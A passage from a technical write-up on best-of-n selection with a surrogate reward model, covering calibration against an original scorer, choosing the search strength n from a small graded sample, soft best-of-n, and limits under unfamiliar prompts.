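| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

Most of the gain over a single answer comes from selection, and calibration adds at most 3.4 points. Calibration adds nothing for Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four, probably because the other models' scores add little information about its answers. For Gemma's and Qwen2's answers, most of the weight goes to Phi-3.5-mini's score, so part of the benefit comes from identifying which scorer to trust.

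### Setting the search strength from a small sample

A developer who can consult the original scorer only before deployment should use it on responses that the surrogate selects, because random responses reveal little about rare errors. In the example where 1% of responses are overrated and bad, 200 random responses, one per prompt, would include about two of them, while the best-of-64 winners for the same prompts would include about 95.

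For best-of-n, the procedure can be simple:

1. The base model writes 64 responses to each of 200 typical prompts, and the surrogate scores them all.
2. For each prompt, the developer finds the surrogate's favourite among the first 1, 4, 16 and 64 responses.
3. The original scorer grades those winners, which takes at most 800 calls instead of 12,800.
4. The developer plots average quality against n and picks the smallest n whose result is close to the best.

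If quality has a standard deviation of 1, each average has a standard error of about 0.07, which is easily small enough to distinguish 0.77 at n = 16 from −0.08 at n = 64, but too large to locate the exact peak. Preferring the smaller n saves computation. It also guards against the same selection problem on a smaller scale, since the setting with the highest measured quality probably scored high partly by luck.

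If the original scorer can grade all M responses to a prompt, averaging over every possible batch of n responses gives a less noisy curve. When the surrogate ranks the responses from lowest to highest, the i-th response is the highest-ranked in a random batch with probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(M, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose four responses, in that order, have true qualities of 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3. The average quality of the selected response is 0.50 for n = 1, 0.55 for n = 2, 0.45 for n = 3 and 0.30 for n = 4, so n = 2 is best for this prompt.

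The same graded pool can tune soft best-of-n, because changing β only changes the weights of existing responses. Token-by-token guidance and beam search generate new text for every setting, so the developer has to grade a separate sample for each β or beam width. With enough labels, training a new selector may be better than tuning the old one. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) shows when this is possible in principle for pass-or-fail rewards.

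The calibration applies only to the same base model and to prompts similar to those in the calibration sample. In the beam-search experiments, leaving Level 5 problems out of the training data increased the outcome value model's shortfall at 32 solutions from 23.9% to 32.8%. A surrogate distilled from stronger verifiers can fail in the same way on unfamiliar questions. A developer who expects harder or less familiar prompts should include them in the sample, or use a weaker search until the original scorer can grade responses to some of them.
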